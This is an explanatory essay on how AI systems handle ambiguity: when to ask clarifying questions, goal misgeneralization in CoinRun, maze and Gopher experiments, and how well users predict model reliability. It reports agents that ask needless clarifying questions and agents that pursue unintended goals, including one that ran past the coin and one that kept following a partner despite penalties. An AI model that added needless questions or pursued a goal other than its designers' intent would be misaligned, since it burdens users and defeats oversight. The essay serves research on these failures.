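Whether an unintended choice has bad enough consequences to count as a failure depends on how the answer is used. Suppose that answering X puts a sentence in a public archive and answering Y keeps it private. If the intended rule concerns names, answering X exposes someone, a loss of 10. If it concerns negation, answering Y holds back a harmless sentence, a loss of 1. With even odds, the expected loss is 5 for X and 0.5 for Y. A learner that is 75% sure the rule concerns negation should still answer Y, because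 the expected loss is 2.5 for X and 0.75 for Y. It should answer X only if it is more than about 91% sure, so sharing the majority's reading is not enough to justify acting on it.

### Asking instead of guessing

A good learner might avoid both answers by asking which feature matters. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

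V = (expected result of the best action after hearing the reply) − (expected result of the best action now).

In the archive example with even odds, the best action without asking has an expected loss of 0.5. A clear reply would remove that loss, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption causes a loss of less than 0.5.

This differs from asking the question that would remove the most uncertainty. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has a model choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, which narrows the possible solutions fastest. But some uncertainty doesn't matter. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food.

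Models don't always ask for clarification when they could. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for different films. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked the questions, the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. Some of that recognition came from calling too many questions ambiguous, since most models were worse at identifying clear ones. The comparison doesn't include how often people would ask for clarification.

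Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. *LHAW* (2026) let agents ask a simulated user about details missing from long tasks. Counting only trials in which the model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of trials, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

Training can help a model choose its questions. M R and colleagues hid details of image descriptions from a small language model and rewarded it for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced images closer to what they wanted, with fewer questions and in less time.

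A system that can ask people questions still needs an inductive bias. Shah and colleagues discuss a system that keeps every rule that fits its training and defers to people when those rules give different answers, but they warn that it may be too cautious if every rule has to give the same answer before it acts. If it considered every possible rule, it would have to ask about every AmbiBench sentence that had no label yet. To ask fewer questions, it has to ignore rules such as the one about the letter h, and how people read the examples is one guide to which rules it can safely ignore.

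### Goals that fit the training

Training can leave a system's goal ambiguous, just as a prompt can leave a rule ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to train an agent on a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

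Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent shows it when it keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal and therefore earns little reward. To separate this from mere incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed responses without a goal. Their formal definition requires low reward and

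p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average, meaning that the path is more probable if the agent has a goal.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea to systems trained without reinforcement learning. Their definition requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but that its behaviour fit some other goal. A system counts as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would be enough to make it do the task well. It doesn't have to want anything or represent a goal internally. The problem differs from rewarding the wrong thing, because every reward in training may have been correct.

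*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviours are optimal for both in every training situation. An agent trained this way may pursue the unintended goal outside those situations. Which goal it pursues depends on its inductive biases and on chance, since its training score is the same either way.

Under both definitions, whether behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The same behaviour would have been a success if the designer had wanted yellow things. An ideal learner with no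 reason to favour shape or colour could have chosen either object.

Shah and colleagues' language-model example is less evenly balanced. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, a description of a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". The system asks for any unknown values, then gives the answer. They followed the description with ten worked examples, each using an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as −3 − f + q.

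Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not just learned to ask two questions. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 and answered 8 only after the user supplied it. This behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering", which also fits all ten examples. The written description excludes that rule, because it covers expressions with no unknowns and requires an answer when nothing is missing. Gopher therefore failed by the designer's standard and by that of an ideal learner, though the only consequence was a needless question. A current model would almost certainly answer 8 without asking a question.

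### What a human control group would add

Shah and colleagues did not give the arithmetic task to people. Most people would presumably answer 8, but comparing two groups could show how much the description contributes. One group would read the description and the ten examples, and the other would read only the examples. If the second group often asked a needless question and the first did not, the description would have made the intended rule available, and Gopher's mistake would be a failure to use it. If neither group asked, ordinary knowledge of numbers would have been enough to infer the rule. Even if nobody in a group of 60 asked a needless question, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

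Testing people on CoinRun would need more care because they know that players usually collect coins, while the agent started with no knowledge of games. A fairer test would replace the coin with an unfamiliar symbol and let people learn from the score alone. If many of them also ran past the symbol to the end of the level, the training levels would be a poor guide to the goal. If almost all of them went to the symbol, the agent's choice would reflect its own inductive bias.

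In the maze, people and agents may not face the same choices even when they are shown identical pictures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze. The agents received each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could treat a green line as the same object. When the test offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line, which looks like a preference for shape over colour.

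Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of the apparent choice between colour and shape to the image channel an agent used. Agents trained the same way could differ just because of the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. People can't see the channels separately, so a human control group would show how people read the picture but not which rules the agent could have learned from its data. Comparing people with a single agent would also be a mistake, since another training run might have produced the opposite preference.

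A control group could also identify failures to use new evidence. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When they then paired it with a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following and collected penalties, although it could observe each one. If people in the same situation stopped following after a few penalties, that would show the evidence was usable, and the agent's behaviour would count as a failure even if its original training had been ambiguous.

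Better training examples may help regardless of who is at fault, so their success doesn't show that the old examples were to blame. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to emphasize such levels automatically. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would with the best possible behaviour. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare levels that separate the coin from the end have little influence. Training that minimizes the greatest regret concentrates on those levels, and in simple grid worlds it made agents more robust to goal misgeneralization.

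### What people expect of a model

Users also generalize about models. Someone who sees a model answer one question correctly forms an expectation about how it will do on the next, and uses that expectation to decide what to delegate to the model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that a more capable model can do worse if its performance doesn't match these expectations.

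In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will make no mistakes because the user gives it only arithmetic, even though the second can answer every question the first can.

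To study such expectations, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. A small language model trained on the survey was able, 81% of the time, to distinguish a pair of questions that changed people's estimates from a pair that did not. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

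Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. For a user who would rely on a model when it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best score was only 0.392, so the models were almost equally bad. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on questions that a model gets wrong, and people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of answering those correctly. All eight models are now old, and the comparison used predicted expectations instead of new judgements from people.

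Later work suggests that experience corrects these expectations only partly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of a model began the next with an opinion about 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Such mistaken expectations matter because, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues, a model that is good on average can still be hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

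These findings give a reason, unrelated to blame, to care about human-like choices. A user can prepare for a misreading that most people would make by adding an example that excludes it, but is less likely to think of excluding a rule based on the order of colour numbers. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that systems built on the processes behind human thought would fail in ways that people can understand, anticipate and correct. For people and AI systems to work together, Ilievski and colleagues require only that the results of the system's generalization match human concepts, even if the process that produces them does not.

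Vafa and colleagues asked whether people can predict that a model will be right. To test whether people can predict how a model will interpret ambiguous examples, researchers could show them an AmbiBench prompt and ask which label a particular model will give. They could then reveal the answer and ask again about a prompt with other features. If people's predictions improved, a model with unusual preferences might still be predictable to its regular users.
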